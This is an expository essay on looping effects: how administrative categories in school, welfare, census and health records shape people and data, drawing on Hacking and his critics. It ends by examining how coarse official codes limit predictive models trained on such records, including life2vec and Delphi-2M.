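# Inherited administrative categories and looping effects in systems trained on records

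## Records, categories and the looping effect

Governments, schools, hospitals and welfare offices sort people into categories to run programmes. These categories determine who receives a benefit, which child gets a classroom assistant, or what an insurer will pay for. An administrative record is an entry about a person that an organisation keeps for these purposes, such as a benefit file, a school record or an insurance claim. Every record must use a classification scheme, a fixed list of categories with rules for assigning them.

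Machine-learning systems find statistical patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Administrative records are a convenient source of cases because offices already hold many of them in a uniform format. But people react to the categories they are recorded under, and so do the officials who assign those categories. A category can change the people it covers, which can then lead experts or officials to revise it. Philosophers of science call this process the looping effect. A model trained on records becomes part of this loop because earlier classification shaped its training data, and decisions based on its output shape later data.

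### One pupil's file

A hypothetical nine-year-old's school file holds her date of birth, her attendance, her reading scores and a field for her main disability, which accepts one code from a list. After an assessment, staff enter "autism". The file keeps the code but loses most of what shaped it: her behaviour, the criteria in force that year, the other codes on the list, and the judgement of adults who knew which services each code would bring.

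Suppose the school district wants to predict which pupils will have a specialist assistant next year. Its developers gather ten thousand old files. From each file they take some features, the recorded facts that the model uses as input, such as age, attendance and the disability code. They also take a label, the recorded outcome that they want the model to predict. The label is 1 if the district gave the pupil an assistant the following year and 0 if it did not. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns the features into a prediction between 0 and 1.

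Its error is the gap between prediction and label. If the model outputs 0.8 for a pupil who did get an assistant, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. For a pupil who did not, the same output costs 0.64. Training means adjusting the numbers until the average error over all the files is as small as the developers can make it. With xᵢ for the features of pupil i, yᵢ for the label, f for the formula and θ for its adjustable numbers, they look for the θ that minimises

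(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

over the n pupils. A year later the district has new files, and the developers run the procedure again on those. That is retraining.

In this example the autism code is a feature, but it could just as easily be the label if the district wanted to predict which pupils will later receive the code. Either way, the formula contains only entries from files, including the girl's, so a low error means that the model agrees with the records. If one school gives the code readily and another hardly ever does, a model that picks up this difference will score better than one that ignores it.

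### Hacking's account of making up people

In *Kinds of People*, a lecture given at the British Academy in April 2006, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2007) drew together more than twenty years of case studies on how classification affects people. He used the slogan "making up people" for cases where a new scientific classification creates a new way to be a person. His second slogan, "the looping effect", describes the interaction that follows. Studying a kind of person changes the people, so the kind is no longer quite the one investigators set out to study. Hacking calls such kinds "moving targets".

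He opens by imagining the officers of the Persian king Darius dividing conquered peoples into groups for administrative convenience. Tax collectors and recruiters then used these groups and made the divisions firmer, and in time the people in each group came to identify with it. According to the official story, craftsmen brought finer tribute to court every year, and in doing so changed what their people were known for.

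Five elements interact in this story and in all of Hacking's others: the classification, the people in it, the institutions that use it, the knowledge about those people, and the experts who produce and vouch for that knowledge. By institutions Hacking means organisations such as clinics and tax offices. By knowledge he means whatever passes for knowledge at the time, since a false belief affects people just as a true one does when experts teach it widely. He calls the list banal, but thinks it is useful for stopping philosophers from writing as though names alone affected people.

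Multiple personality was Hacking's first case and, he says, a misleadingly easy one. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose it. More and more unhappy people turned up with the symptoms that doctors expected, and then with stranger ones. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen, and the larger number became part of the standard picture of the disorder. Therapists drew out more personalities as part of the treatment. They also settled on a cause, early sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, and patients then recovered memories that fit this theory. Television talk shows spread it. In 1983 Hacking was confident that there would never be "split bars" as there were gay bars, but he visited one in 1991.

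Not every doctor accepted the diagnosis. Hacking recalls one in Ontario who, when a new patient announced that she had multiple personality, demanded to see her health insurance card and told her he was treating only the person named on it. Hacking thinks that if the doctor convinced her, she very probably became a different kind of person from the one she would have been with a doctor who believed in multiple personality.

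Hacking splits the question of whether multiple personality was real into two statements. Statement A is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Statement B is that being a multiple was "not a way to be a person" in 1955. Nobody then understood themselves as a multiple or dealt with family, employers and counsellors as one, but by 1985 some people did. Enthusiasts for the diagnosis reject A because they think people with several personalities existed in 1955 but went undiagnosed. Sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. Both can accept B, and Hacking holds that looping works through the change B describes.

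For high-functioning autism, he thinks A is plainly false, because people with those traits surely existed in 1950. B is still plausible, because nobody could grow up with a diagnosis of infantile autism before the child psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced it in 1943. Some of the children who received it later acquired language and social skills while keeping certain autistic traits, and they gave doctors the idea of a kind of autistic adult that the original concept had not included. Other adults who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in the description, and the class grew quickly.

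A count of diagnoses cannot show on its own which of these things has happened. An early count from school and social services in Camberwell, a district of London, put autism at about 4.5 children in 10,000. By the time of the lecture, some counts had reached 60 in 10,000. Two of the likely reasons Hacking gives require no change in the children. Teachers, social workers and health services had become alert to the symptoms, and the criteria had widened from a core set of symptoms to a spectrum. He also traced an American figure that made headlines in 2006 to a survey of parents. Interviewers had asked them whether a doctor or other health care provider had ever told them that their child had autism, so the survey measured diagnoses that parents remembered.

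Hacking lists ten "engines" that drive the making up of people. The first seven are engines of discovery: investigators count a kind of person, quantify it, create norms for it, correlate it with other things, and try to medicalise, biologise and geneticise it. The eighth is normalisation, the effort to bring unusual people closer to the norm, as behavioural therapy does for autism. The ninth is bureaucracy. The tenth is resistance, when people take control of their category back from the experts, as the gay pride movement did. Hacking insists that none of this casts doubt on the objectivity of what the sciences find.

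Hacking makes a point of being positive about bureaucracy. Most prosperous countries have offices that pick out children with developmental problems early in their schooling and assign them to special services. The officials see this as an objective way to find out who needs help, but their criteria also define who counts as autistic, which is why he writes that "Autism is among other things a bureaucratic concept". Welfare programmes can have a similar effect. After France introduced a guaranteed minimum income, the RMI, French speakers soon had a noun, *rmiste*, for a person who lived on it.

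A predictive model fits into this list as a correlating engine that uses bureaucratic records. It finds correlations among people whom officials have already sorted into categories.

### What the critics dispute

Hacking's earlier work had made the stronger claim that feedback sets kinds of people apart from natural kinds such as gold or tigers. The philosopher Rachel Cooper (2004) disputed this in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, arguing that classification can also change plants and animals. Outlawing marijuana moved the plants into attics and wardrobes and changed how they look. When judges name a sheep Best in Show, they influence how breeders shape later sheep. Hacking's answer was that people respond because they are aware of how others describe them. Cooper accepts this difference but denies that it matters. Only bacteria respond to antibiotics, she argues, yet nobody concludes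 that kinds of bacteria are not natural kinds.

One of Cooper's comparisons is also useful outside that dispute. A woman sees pictures of the ideal figure, decides she is too fat, and loses weight, so ideas have changed her body. The first Miss World looks rather plump to present-day viewers of the old photographs, though the photographs have not changed. Cooper groups multiple personality with the first case, because some patients actually started barking. Administrative data contain both kinds of change, and the same field can record either.

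In *Kinds behaving badly*, Sophie Allen (2018) argues against Cooper for a distinction between human and non-human cases. The metaphysical debate continues, but both sides accept that the feedback occurs.

In *Interactive Kinds*, Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2009) disputed that looping effects require awareness of being classified. Some 15,000 years ago, on most current estimates, people began to single out the tamer wolves. Over many generations of breeding, the animals became dogs, and people needed new names for them and later for their breeds. This loop did not require any dog to understand the concept "domestic animal". On Khalidi's reading, some of Hacking's human cases don't require people to know their own classification either; it can be enough that others treat them in line with it. Our pupil may never see her file, but her teachers and parents have seen it, which would be enough for a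 looping effect.

Whether categories of people are really unstable is a separate question. Khalidi addresses it only in a footnote, where he allows that such kinds may stay stable long enough for scientists to study them. Jonathan Tsou (2025) makes it his main complaint in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*. He distinguishes classificatory feedback from looping and thinks Hacking conflated the two. Classificatory feedback occurs when a classification changes the experience or behaviour of the people in it. Looping occurs only when enough of those people change in the same way that experts have to revise the classification. On this view, feedback is everywhere and looping is much rarer. A diagnosis of HIV changes a patient's life and may bring stress and stigma, but the diagnostic criteria stay the same and the same drugs work, because a virus underlies the category.

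Tsou extends the argument to schizophrenia and, with qualifications, to depression. A cross-cultural study for the World Health Organization found a common core of depressive symptoms across the countries it covered, including sadness, anxiety and lack of energy. Yet patients in China more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, while Western patients more typically complain of guilt. So a stable condition may have local subtypes that do loop. Tsou concedes in a note that one could read Hacking as claiming only that some categories loop, in which case much of the disagreement disappears.

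Tsou seems right that Hacking's cases do not support a claim about every category of people. Whether the stability that Tsou describes carries over to training data depends on the label. It does if the label is a blood test for a virus. If the label is a code that staff choose from a list, the code may change even when the underlying condition is stable. Feedback can also disrupt a model without any revision of the category. Suppose patients visit clinics more often once they know that they have HIV. For a model that uses clinic visits as a feature, the relation between visits and illness has changed, even though the definition of HIV has not.

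Autism shows how easily the condition and the code are confused. In a 1999 book, Hacking supposed that childhood autism had an underlying neurological pathology, P, which was unaffected by whether anyone discovered it, while the public idea of autism continued to interact with autistic children. He therefore called autism both an "indifferent" and an "interactive" kind. Tsou (2007), in *Hacking on the Looping Effects of Psychiatric Classifications*, objected that Hacking had defined those terms as mutually exclusive, and had slid from talking about classifications to talking about the things they classify. Jessica Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, describes a human interactive kind more clearly, as a hybrid of a base kind and its associated social status. For the pupil, the base would be her traits and the status would be whatever follows from having the code. Laimann also stresses that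 feedback can stabilise a kind as well as unsettle it, so people may be reacting to a category even if it has not changed for decades.

Hacking replied in the notes to the published lecture and conceded more than Cooper had asked for. He wrote that there is no such thing as a natural kind, and so no human kind to contrast with it, and that her "astute" paper had not got to the root of the trouble. He also withdrew his later label, interactive kinds: "Interaction, yes, but interactive kinds as a distinct class, no." He continued to call people moving targets, so Tsou's complaint still applies to the lecture. But without the special class, his remaining claim is a causal one about particular categories, which one can check case by case.

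### Four routes from a category to the data

Checking a case for a looping effect means finding out what changed. Rico Hauswald's *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds* (2016) sorts looping effects by whether they affect an individual, a category or a kind. For data, it is more useful to ask how a change gets into the record, which can happen in four ways.

People may come to understand themselves differently. The girl reads about autism, finds that it makes sense of her school days, and tells her teacher that the canteen is too loud instead of staying at home with a stomach ache, so her recorded attendance rises. The adults who recognised themselves in descriptions of high-functioning autism are another example.

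People may also act strategically, without changing how they see themselves. Parents who know that the code brings an assistant can ask for a second assessment and describe the child's worst days to the psychologist. People can also act strategically to leave a category. In Khalidi's sketch of how the label "child abuser" works, some people given the label reject it and change their behaviour so that it no longer fits.

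It can be hard for an observer to tell whether someone has come to see themselves differently or is making a calculated response. Bauer and Gill (2023) found in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that people shown badly wrong algorithmic scores shifted their behaviour towards them. The results are consistent with anchoring, in which a person's judgement moves towards a number they have seen, but also with people using the score as a moral excuse for doing what suited them.

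Institutions may treat people differently because of their category, whatever those people think or want. Once a category code is in a girl's file, her school moves her to a smaller class. A specialist observes her every month and writes down habits that nobody would have noted in another child. The teaching may improve her reading, and the specialist's notes will make her file longer.

Institutions also determine who appears in which records. Most patients diagnosed with multiple personality were women, and Khalidi reports that Hacking cited one researcher's guess that this was because men with the condition ended up in the criminal justice system. If the guess is right, a model trained on clinic files would treat being female as a strong sign of the disorder, even though the link partly reflected which institution held a person's records.

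Sometimes only the record changes. If a school district widens its criteria for autism over the summer, a boy whose file said "language disorder" in June may have "autism" in his file in September, even though he is the same boy in the same class. Body weight is a clearer example. Hacking notes that in 1998 the World Health Organization defined as overweight anyone whose body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was above 25. Someone with an index of 26 could enter the category that year without gaining weight. The data change as soon as the person is reclassified, although strictly speaking there is no loop until somebody responds to the new entry.

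A developer who has only the files sees much the same thing in all four cases: pupils with given features now have different codes or outcomes. Retraining will usually bring the error back down whatever the cause, but it is not always the right response. If the pupils themselves have changed, the retrained model reflects a real change. If the district rewrote its criteria, someone has to convert the old files to the new criteria before comparing them with the new files. If parents have learned what to tell the psychologist, the retrained model will reproduce their success. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the files, such as assessing the same children under the old and new criteria, or talking to the people who fill in the forms.

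### The loop in order

Khalidi breaks the multiple-personality case into five stages. Experts introduce a concept and a name; they classify certain people and treat them accordingly; some of those people come to identify with the kind; they acquire new properties; and the experts change the concept or their beliefs about it. Records and a model add steps of their own:

1. An office draws up a classification scheme in order to run a programme.
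2. Staff assign its categories to people and enter them in records.
3. Developers take features and labels from the records and train a model.
4. Officials use the model's predictions when they make decisions about people. Where deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict, researchers speak of performative prediction.
5. People and institutions respond to the category, to the prediction or to both, by any of the four routes.
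6. Staff enter the results as new records, under whatever rules then apply.
7. Developers retrain the model on the new records and officials go on using it, so the sequence from decision to retraining can repeat many times under one scheme.
8. Experts or officials revise the scheme itself, and staff begin to assign the new categories while the older files still carry the old ones.

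## How censuses and welfare offices made the categories

Most of the classification schemes used in today's records are older than the computers that store them. Officials and statisticians created these schemes to settle a particular argument or run a particular programme. Later offices kept them, often long after the argument was over, because so much else depended on them.

### Treating unlike people as equal

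States have counted and taxed people since antiquity, but Hacking dates the habit of counting in earnest and publishing the results to after 1815. Suicide and crime were early subjects. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet used such figures to describe an "average man", whose height or propensity to crime was the mean for the population, and he treated the differences between actual people as scatter around that mean. Calculating an average requires first deciding which people to include.

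A census table may put bank clerks and coal-yard clerks in one row, though their work and pay differ. To group them, statisticians need an agreed rule for treating them as the same. The French statistician Desrosières (2011) writes of such "conventions of equivalence" in *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*. A convention can suit a purpose well or badly, but studying the clerks more closely cannot show which convention is right.

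Desrosières worked at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, where researchers in the 1970s began to study the history of their own categories. One group traced the official list of industries back to the eighteenth century. Officials had first grouped firms by raw material, later by production technique, and then by what the products were for. These changes could move a saddler from one industry to another even though his work stayed the same. At a 1976 conference between the institute and historians, the historians mostly asked for long, unbroken series of figures, while the statisticians kept urging them to ask where the figures came from.

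INSEE's list of occupations, which Jean Porte constructed in the early 1950s, mixed two methods. It defined some categories by general criteria and formed others by grouping jobs that resembled a typical case. Marxist and neoclassical economists both objected because they wanted the list to follow a single principle, though they disagreed about which one.

Desrosières also describes a circularity that the economist Bénédicte Reynaud found in French wage statistics. Employers and unions negotiated agreements that divided workers into job categories. Statisticians then used those categories in pay surveys and "rediscovered" the management model behind the agreements. Pay followed job category largely because the negotiators had arranged it that way.

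In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine and government, Bowker and Star (1999) describe a stronger version, which they call convergence. Suppose doctors classify every disease by its physical signs, record only those signs and offer only physical treatments. Schizophrenia could then appear in the records only as a disorder of brain chemistry, whether or not it is one.

### Britain's five classes

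Britain's official class scheme came out of an argument about heredity. Eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries worried about whether the upper and middle classes were having enough children to replace themselves. Their opponents, the environmentalists, attributed differences in health and family size to social conditions. T. H. C. Stevenson, a medical statistician at the General Register Office, was an environmentalist who favoured public-health measures. According to Rose (1995), in *Official Social Classifications in the UK*, Stevenson developed the scheme to test and disprove the eugenicists' theories.

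Stevenson thought of society as three classes, but his scheme, which the office published in 1913, had eight. He put intermediate classes between the three and added separate groups for mining, textiles and agriculture. In 1921 the office folded those industrial groups into the other classes, leaving five, ranked from professional occupations in class I to unskilled ones in class V.

Szreter (1984), in *The Genesis of the Registrar-General's Social Classification of Occupations*, lists five assumptions behind this ranking of occupations. Three of them are that a single scale of status covers the whole nation, that it takes essentially the same form in every locality, and that occupation is the best single sign of a person's place on it.

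People were assigned a class based on their occupation and were not asked which class they belonged to. A coder first assigned each person to an occupational group. Everyone in a group was initially given the same class, whatever they earned and however long they had spent in school. Some people were then reclassified by rank. A foreman whose occupation fell in class IV or V moved up to class III, and most managers went into class II. Officials and the experts they consulted used their judgement to decide which class each occupation belonged to.

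For decades researchers used the scheme to show that death rates rise steadily from the top class to the bottom. Rose reports persuasive evidence that the officials who revised the classes in 1921 already knew the death rates and took them into account. In 1928 Stevenson cited the smooth gradient as a sign that the scheme worked. The gradient may still have been real, since moving a few occupations between classes cannot make poor people die younger. But its smoothness is weak evidence for anything, because the revisers helped produce it.

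The office kept the same five numbered classes but repeatedly changed which occupations belonged to them. In 1931 it moved male clerks from class II to class III, and in 1960 it moved airline pilots from class III to class II. In 1980 it changed the official basis for ranking occupations from "standing within the community" to skill, without explaining the principles behind the change. Even so, only about 7 per cent of cases changed class when coders applied both the 1970 and the 1980 procedures to the same data.

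### How "the unemployed" became a countable group

People had lost their jobs and gone hungry long before any office had a category for them. In the 1870s the word "unemployed" mostly referred to people who did not normally work. On *Hard Times*, an episode of the American history programme BackStory, the historian Alexander Keyssar gives a child under ten and a woman over fifty as typical examples.

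Massachusetts made the first official count of the unemployed in 1878, during a long depression. The head of its labour bureau, Carroll Wright, thought popular estimates of joblessness were wild exaggerations and diagnosed "industrial hypochondria". According to Public Seminar's *the unemployment rate is not a fact*, he counted only men over eighteen who, in a state assessor's judgement, "really want employment". The total, fewer than 30,000, left out women laid off by the mills and men who the assessors did not believe wanted work.

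Casual workers were harder to classify, because a docker who found work two days a week was neither in a steady job nor out of work. Around 1900, reformers in Britain, France and the United States wanted to eliminate this middle condition, so that such a man would either get regular work or join the unemployed, and the category of unemployment partly reflected this aim.

The British government introduced compulsory unemployment benefits in 1911 but began a census of people out of work only in 1931 (Reynaud and Lagneau-Ymonet, 2020, *The making of a category of economic understanding in Great Britain (1880–1931)*). For those twenty years, officials decided who counted as unemployed for the purpose of paying benefits, without a census of the group as a whole.

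The definition of unemployment now used around the world was developed in the United States in the late 1930s. Card (2011), in *Origins of the Unemployment Rate*, traces it to researchers at the Census Bureau and the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency that gave jobs to people without work. They counted as unemployed anyone who was not working but actively looking for work. They first used this rule in a follow-up to a 1937 census of unemployment, and then in a monthly survey that began in December 1939. The rule replaced an official's opinion of what a man really wanted with a question about what he was doing. Under it, a person who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed, even if they haven't found a job.

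The French economist Salais, in *L'économie des conventions*, argues that social facts such as unemployment are invented jointly through statistics, law, public policy and management techniques. The British and American histories fit that description fairly well, though in Britain law came first and in the United States researchers did much of the defining.

### Three times the cost of food

The American poverty line is easier to analyze because Mollie Orshansky, the Social Security Administration economist who created it, published her calculations. Fisher (1992) explains in *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds* that she wanted to compare the risks of low income among different kinds of families with children, not to define poverty for the whole country.

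There was an accepted minimum for food, but not for housing, clothing or medical care. The Department of Agriculture issued food plans at several levels of cost. The cheapest, the economy plan of 1961, was for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". In a 1955 survey, families of three or more people had spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. Orshansky assumed that an average family that had to economise would cut food and everything else by the same proportion. She also assumed that when its food spending fell to the cost of the economy plan, the rest of its budget would be minimal but adequate too. She therefore set the threshold at three times the cost of the plan.

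For a non-farm family of four in 1963, the poverty threshold averaged $3,128 a year, three times a food budget of about $1,043, or $20 a week. Other reasonable choices would have given quite different thresholds. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own spending survey, which had less detailed questions about food, implied a multiplier of just over four, which would have put the threshold above $4,170 on the same food budget. Orshansky used a multiplier of 3.7 for couples and set the threshold for a person living alone at 80 per cent of the couple's. She set the threshold for farm families at 60 per cent of the non-farm one, since they grew much of their own food and could count most of their housing as part of the farm.

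The poverty line's multiplier came from the average share of income that families at every income level spent on food, which was a third. It was therefore a judgement about what counts as adequate, with ordinary families as the standard. Fisher says that one of the most common mistakes about the line is to think that the third was what poor families spent. The food plan was also tight, and only about one in ten families who spent that little on food had a good diet.

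Orshansky also had to compare her thresholds with before-tax incomes, because the only good national survey recorded those. She knew the multiplier was based on after-tax income and expected the mismatch to understate poverty a little.

In May 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty, adopted the thresholds as its working definition of poverty. Three years later the Social Security Administration tried to update them. Using a newer economy food plan would have raised the thresholds by 8 per cent. Also using a newer multiplier, as some at the meeting suggested, would have raised them by 25 to 30 per cent. Technical staff from several agencies agreed to the 8 per cent increase, but their superiors, notably at the Office of Economic Opportunity and the Council of Economic Advisers, rejected the agreement. The dispute was partly about statistical method,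 but the Office of Economic Opportunity also used the thresholds to decide who was eligible for some of its programmes, so raising them would have affected its budgets and rules. In July 1968 the Bureau of the Budget ordered the Census Bureau not to change the thresholds.

The following year a committee tied the 1963 thresholds to consumer prices and raised the farm ratio, but left the food plan and the multiplier as they were. In August 1969 the Bureau of the Budget told all federal agencies to use the revised thresholds for statistics. No agency received primary responsibility for maintaining the definition. In 1973 a subcommittee recommended an update every ten years, but the recommendation had no effect. A 1976 report to Congress recommended no specific changes. By 1991 the poverty line for a family of four had reached $13,924, still calculated by multiplying the cost of an emergency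 food plan by a spending ratio from 1955 and adjusting for inflation.

One change to the poverty thresholds did get through, after a Justice Department task force found that they discriminated against women. The thresholds were higher for families headed by a man than for families of the same size and composition headed by a woman. The government removed that distinction in 1981, along with the one between farm and non-farm families. The committee that worked on the change had instructions to look for reforms that nobody would see as significantly altering the number of poor people.

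### Disability as a way out of the labour market

In *The Disabled State* (1984), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that disability is an administrative category as well as a medical one. Most adults get their income by working, while a smaller number get it because they are in need. A state that runs both systems has to decide who may leave the first for the second. In a review of the book, Randolph (1987) summarises Stone as arguing that governments came to use medical certification to reconcile the two systems.

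Stone traced the problem back several centuries in Germany, England and the United States. She found elaborate tests for catching beggars who faked their afflictions, and criteria for telling the able from the disabled that kept changing. A doctor's certificate looks more objective than an overseer's suspicion, but offices use both to decide whether to excuse a person from work.

A government worried about costs or short of workers may move the line between those who must work and those who need not, while a person's impairment stays the same for years. Two people with the same damaged spine can therefore have different records if they apply under different rules. Stone's argument holds even if neither of them is pretending.

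### Race in the US census

The first US census, in 1790, sorted people by freedom as well as colour. It counted free white people by sex, all other free people as a single group, and slaves as another (Mandapat 2025, *Counting Race*). The distinction between free and slave affected how many seats each state had in the House of Representatives, because the Constitution based seats on the census and counted a slave as three-fifths of a free person. Census takers in 1800 had a standard questionnaire but could organise the answers as they liked.

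For most of the census's history, enumerators decided each person's race, usually by looking. The Census Bureau began to let people answer for themselves in 1960, and self-report became the norm in 1970, when most households filled in a form sent by post. A category such as "white" could keep the same name after this change, but it recorded how people described themselves rather than how an enumerator judged them.

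In 1977 the federal government set a common standard for its agencies, with four races and a separate ethnic category, Hispanic. It did so in large part because agencies needed comparable figures to enforce the civil-rights laws of the 1960s. An agency cannot show that a city's employers turn away Black applicants at an unusual rate unless employers and census takers use the same categories.

In the 1990s people who identified as multiracial marched on Washington with their families to ask for a form that would let them choose more than one race. Bowker and Star report that many African-American and Hispanic civil-rights groups vigorously opposed the change, calling it a "whitewash" that would blur distinctions on which policy depended. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town have always ticked "Black", and 100 of them now tick two boxes. An official checking whether local firms hire Black residents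 in proportion to their numbers has to decide whether to count 1,000 or 900.

The marchers won in October 1997, when the government allowed multiple answers (it revised the standard again in 2024). They had a good case that the old form misdescribed them, but their opponents could defend it without claiming that it described anyone well. Employers and landlords discriminate by the crude categories they think in, and detecting this may require a crude count.

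### Why the categories last

Bowker and Star see no evidence in the history of standards that the best one wins. The winner may have arrived early, so that other systems grew up around it and made it slow and expensive to change. They expected the 1997 change, which only allowed people to tick a second box, to cost at least several million dollars.

Some categories persist because the law enforces them. Bowker and Star study an extreme case, South Africa under apartheid. From 1950 the state assigned everyone to one of four racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and go to school. Over 100,000 people formally appealed against their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals. Many people plainly did not accept the categories, but their objections made little difference for forty years.

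Money can have the same effect without compulsion, as the 1968 fight over the poverty line showed. It can evidently keep a category in use for years among experts who do not believe in it. In American psychiatry, insurers pay for treatment according to the diagnoses in the DSM, the profession's manual. Psychoanalysts have a different theory of mental illness, but they use the manual's terms to get paid and now also use them as shorthand among themselves.

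The reasons for a category may also become hard to recover. The first International Classification of Diseases had about 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Bowker and Star found that people tend to forget such decisions once a system is running, because the explanation is in an archive, if anyone kept it, or somewhere in the software.

Statistical offices have a better reason than habit for keeping old categories, since a number means little without an earlier one to compare it with. When Rose reviewed Britain's official class schemes in the 1990s, users in central and local government, universities and business agreed unanimously that the country needed official classifications. Departments used them in the deprivation indices that help decide where public money goes. Both officials and academics valued having figures over a long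 period to judge whether a policy had worked. Rose added that a common official standard leaves the government in control of the definitions. That control may worry some readers, but a common standard does stop each department from choosing the definition that makes its results look best.

A fixed scheme can make figures less comparable as society changes. Elias, in *Social Class and the Standard Occupational Classification*, blames the defects of the British classes on the explicit aim, over fifty years or more, of preserving continuity. Between 1981 and 1991, managers were among the fastest-growing groups in the workforce. If some of them had only begun to describe the same job in grander terms, class II would have grown without any change in the work people did. Elias found that the number of people outside managerial occupations who reported managerial duties had also risen, by 60 per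 cent, so grander job descriptions did not account for all of the growth. The class figures alone could not have shown whether the work had changed. The continuity was also partly nominal, since officials had been moving occupations between classes throughout the period.

Elias thought that offices could replace an old scheme without losing the ability to compare new data with old. For the 1991 census, coders recorded occupations in more detail than the office published, so that statisticians could group the same answers under either the new occupational scheme or the one from 1980. The office also recoded a sample of one in every 200 records from the 1981 census under the new scheme. It could do this because it still had people's descriptions of their jobs as well as the codes.

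## How official categories enter a model and its tests

Before a model can use the word "autism" in a pupil's file, developers have to turn it into numbers. How they do this limits which differences between people the model can detect.

### From a code to a number

The simplest method gives every code on the list its own column. If the school district's list has twelve disability codes, each pupil's row has twelve columns, with a 1 under the code in the pupil's file and a 0 under the other eleven. Hospital patients can have several codes at once, so their rows may contain several 1s. *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease* uses this encoding for the hospital diagnoses of 436,407 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It groups the codes into a coarser list of 1,558 conditions and ignores the dates of the diagnoses, so a patient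 who became depressed after breaking a hip has the same row as one who broke a hip years after becoming depressed.

Many newer models keep the order of events. They use the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which processes a sequence of tokens, each drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A chatbot's tokens are usually fragments of words, but a token can also be an official code. A Danish job record with the code 9210, for archiving and copying work, becomes the token POS_9210. The token's name has no meaning for the model, which looks up a list of numbers stored for that token, called an embedding. These numbers start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them, so tokens that appear in similar places in people's histories usually end up with similar numbers.

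Ciston's (2025) guide to machine-learning datasets stresses that people decide what becomes a feature. It also describes research showing that some European states recorded migrants' education and marital status in more specific categories than others did. A developer training one model on all of these records would probably have to use the coarser categories.

### What a coarse code costs

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients share one code, and nothing else in their records distinguishes them. Next year, 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other will be admitted to hospital. The model has to give all 2,000 patients the same predicted risk because their inputs are identical. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the overall rate, 400 in 2,000 or 20 per cent. If the clinic sends a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk above 25 per cent, nobody gets a visit,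 even though the high-risk group includes 300 of the 400 people who will be admitted. With separate codes, the clinic would visit all 1,000 people in that group and reach those 300.

The usual checks would hardly reveal the problem. The model predicts a 20 per cent chance of admission, and 20 per cent of the patients are admitted, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With separate codes, the error would be the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. A manager seeing so small a difference might well decide that the finer code was not worth the extra paperwork. Collecting more files under the shared code would not help, but adding another feature might. If the high-risk patients were mostly older, for instance, the model could use age to recover part of the difference.

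Measurements lose detail too when developers sort them into bins. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blood potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0. Both are too high, but they carry different risks to the heart. A scheme with ten equal-sized bins is likely to put them together, and no later stage of training can recover the lost detail.

Finer codes are not always better. Lee and colleagues trained 156 models on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of patient records, and tested how well each could use a patient's first 24 hours to predict the next 24. Splitting measurements into 20, 30 or 100 bins instead of ten did not consistently improve predictions. Converting the records to a common format that experts had designed for intensive care removed 97.8 per cent of the vocabulary. Predictions improved in four of eight families of outcomes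 and got worse in two. The conversion also changed which events the records included, so the improvements can't be attributed to coarser codes alone. Coarser codes could plausibly help, though, because a code that appears in only a handful of files gives a model little to learn from. Merging it with another code gives the model more cases, but hides any difference in risk between the two codes.

### Life histories made of register codes

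The Danish job token comes from life2vec, a model that Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They turned national labour and health registers for 2008 to 2015 into one sequence of events per resident. They kept the four-digit job codes from the international classification of occupations and divided incomes into 100 bands. Diagnoses came from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 69,000 disease terms. They shortened these codes to their first three characters, leaving 704. Country of origin had two tokens, "Denmark" and "Rest", so immigrants from Norway and Somalia shared the same token.

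The training set covered about 2.3 million people. The researchers required at least twelve income records in 2015, counting pensions and benefits as well as wages, so people with few recorded payments that year are missing. The model first learned to fill in hidden tokens and judge whether events were in the right order. The researchers then trained it on particular questions, such as whether a person no older than 55 would die within four years. On this question, life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 11 per cent better than the other methods they tried. It did better for people with more health events on file. It also predicted answers to four personality questions better than an older type of neural network, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. The researchers describe it as a prototype, and the rules for using the Danish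 data forbid decisions about individuals.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict which diagnosis a person will receive next, and when. Its vocabulary has 1,258 tokens, mostly three-character ICD-10 codes, and each diagnosis enters only once, at the person's age when it was first recorded. Body mass index is divided into three bands: below 22, 22 to 28, and above 28. People with a BMI of 23 and 27 therefore fall in the same band, even though the World Health Organization's threshold for overweight lies between them.

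The accuracy measure is the chance that the model ranks a person who gets a diagnosis above one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 across diseases, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It averaged 0.67 on Danish registers without retraining. A single blood measurement that doctors already use predicted diabetes better than the model did.

Delphi-2M also learned how the records had been put together. UK Biobank combines hospital files, family doctors' files, registries and participants' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. For diseases that appear only in hospital files, the model predicted rates about ten times higher for people who already had another hospital entry. Part of this difference is real, since sick people go to hospital, but the researchers concluded that missing files also contributed to it.

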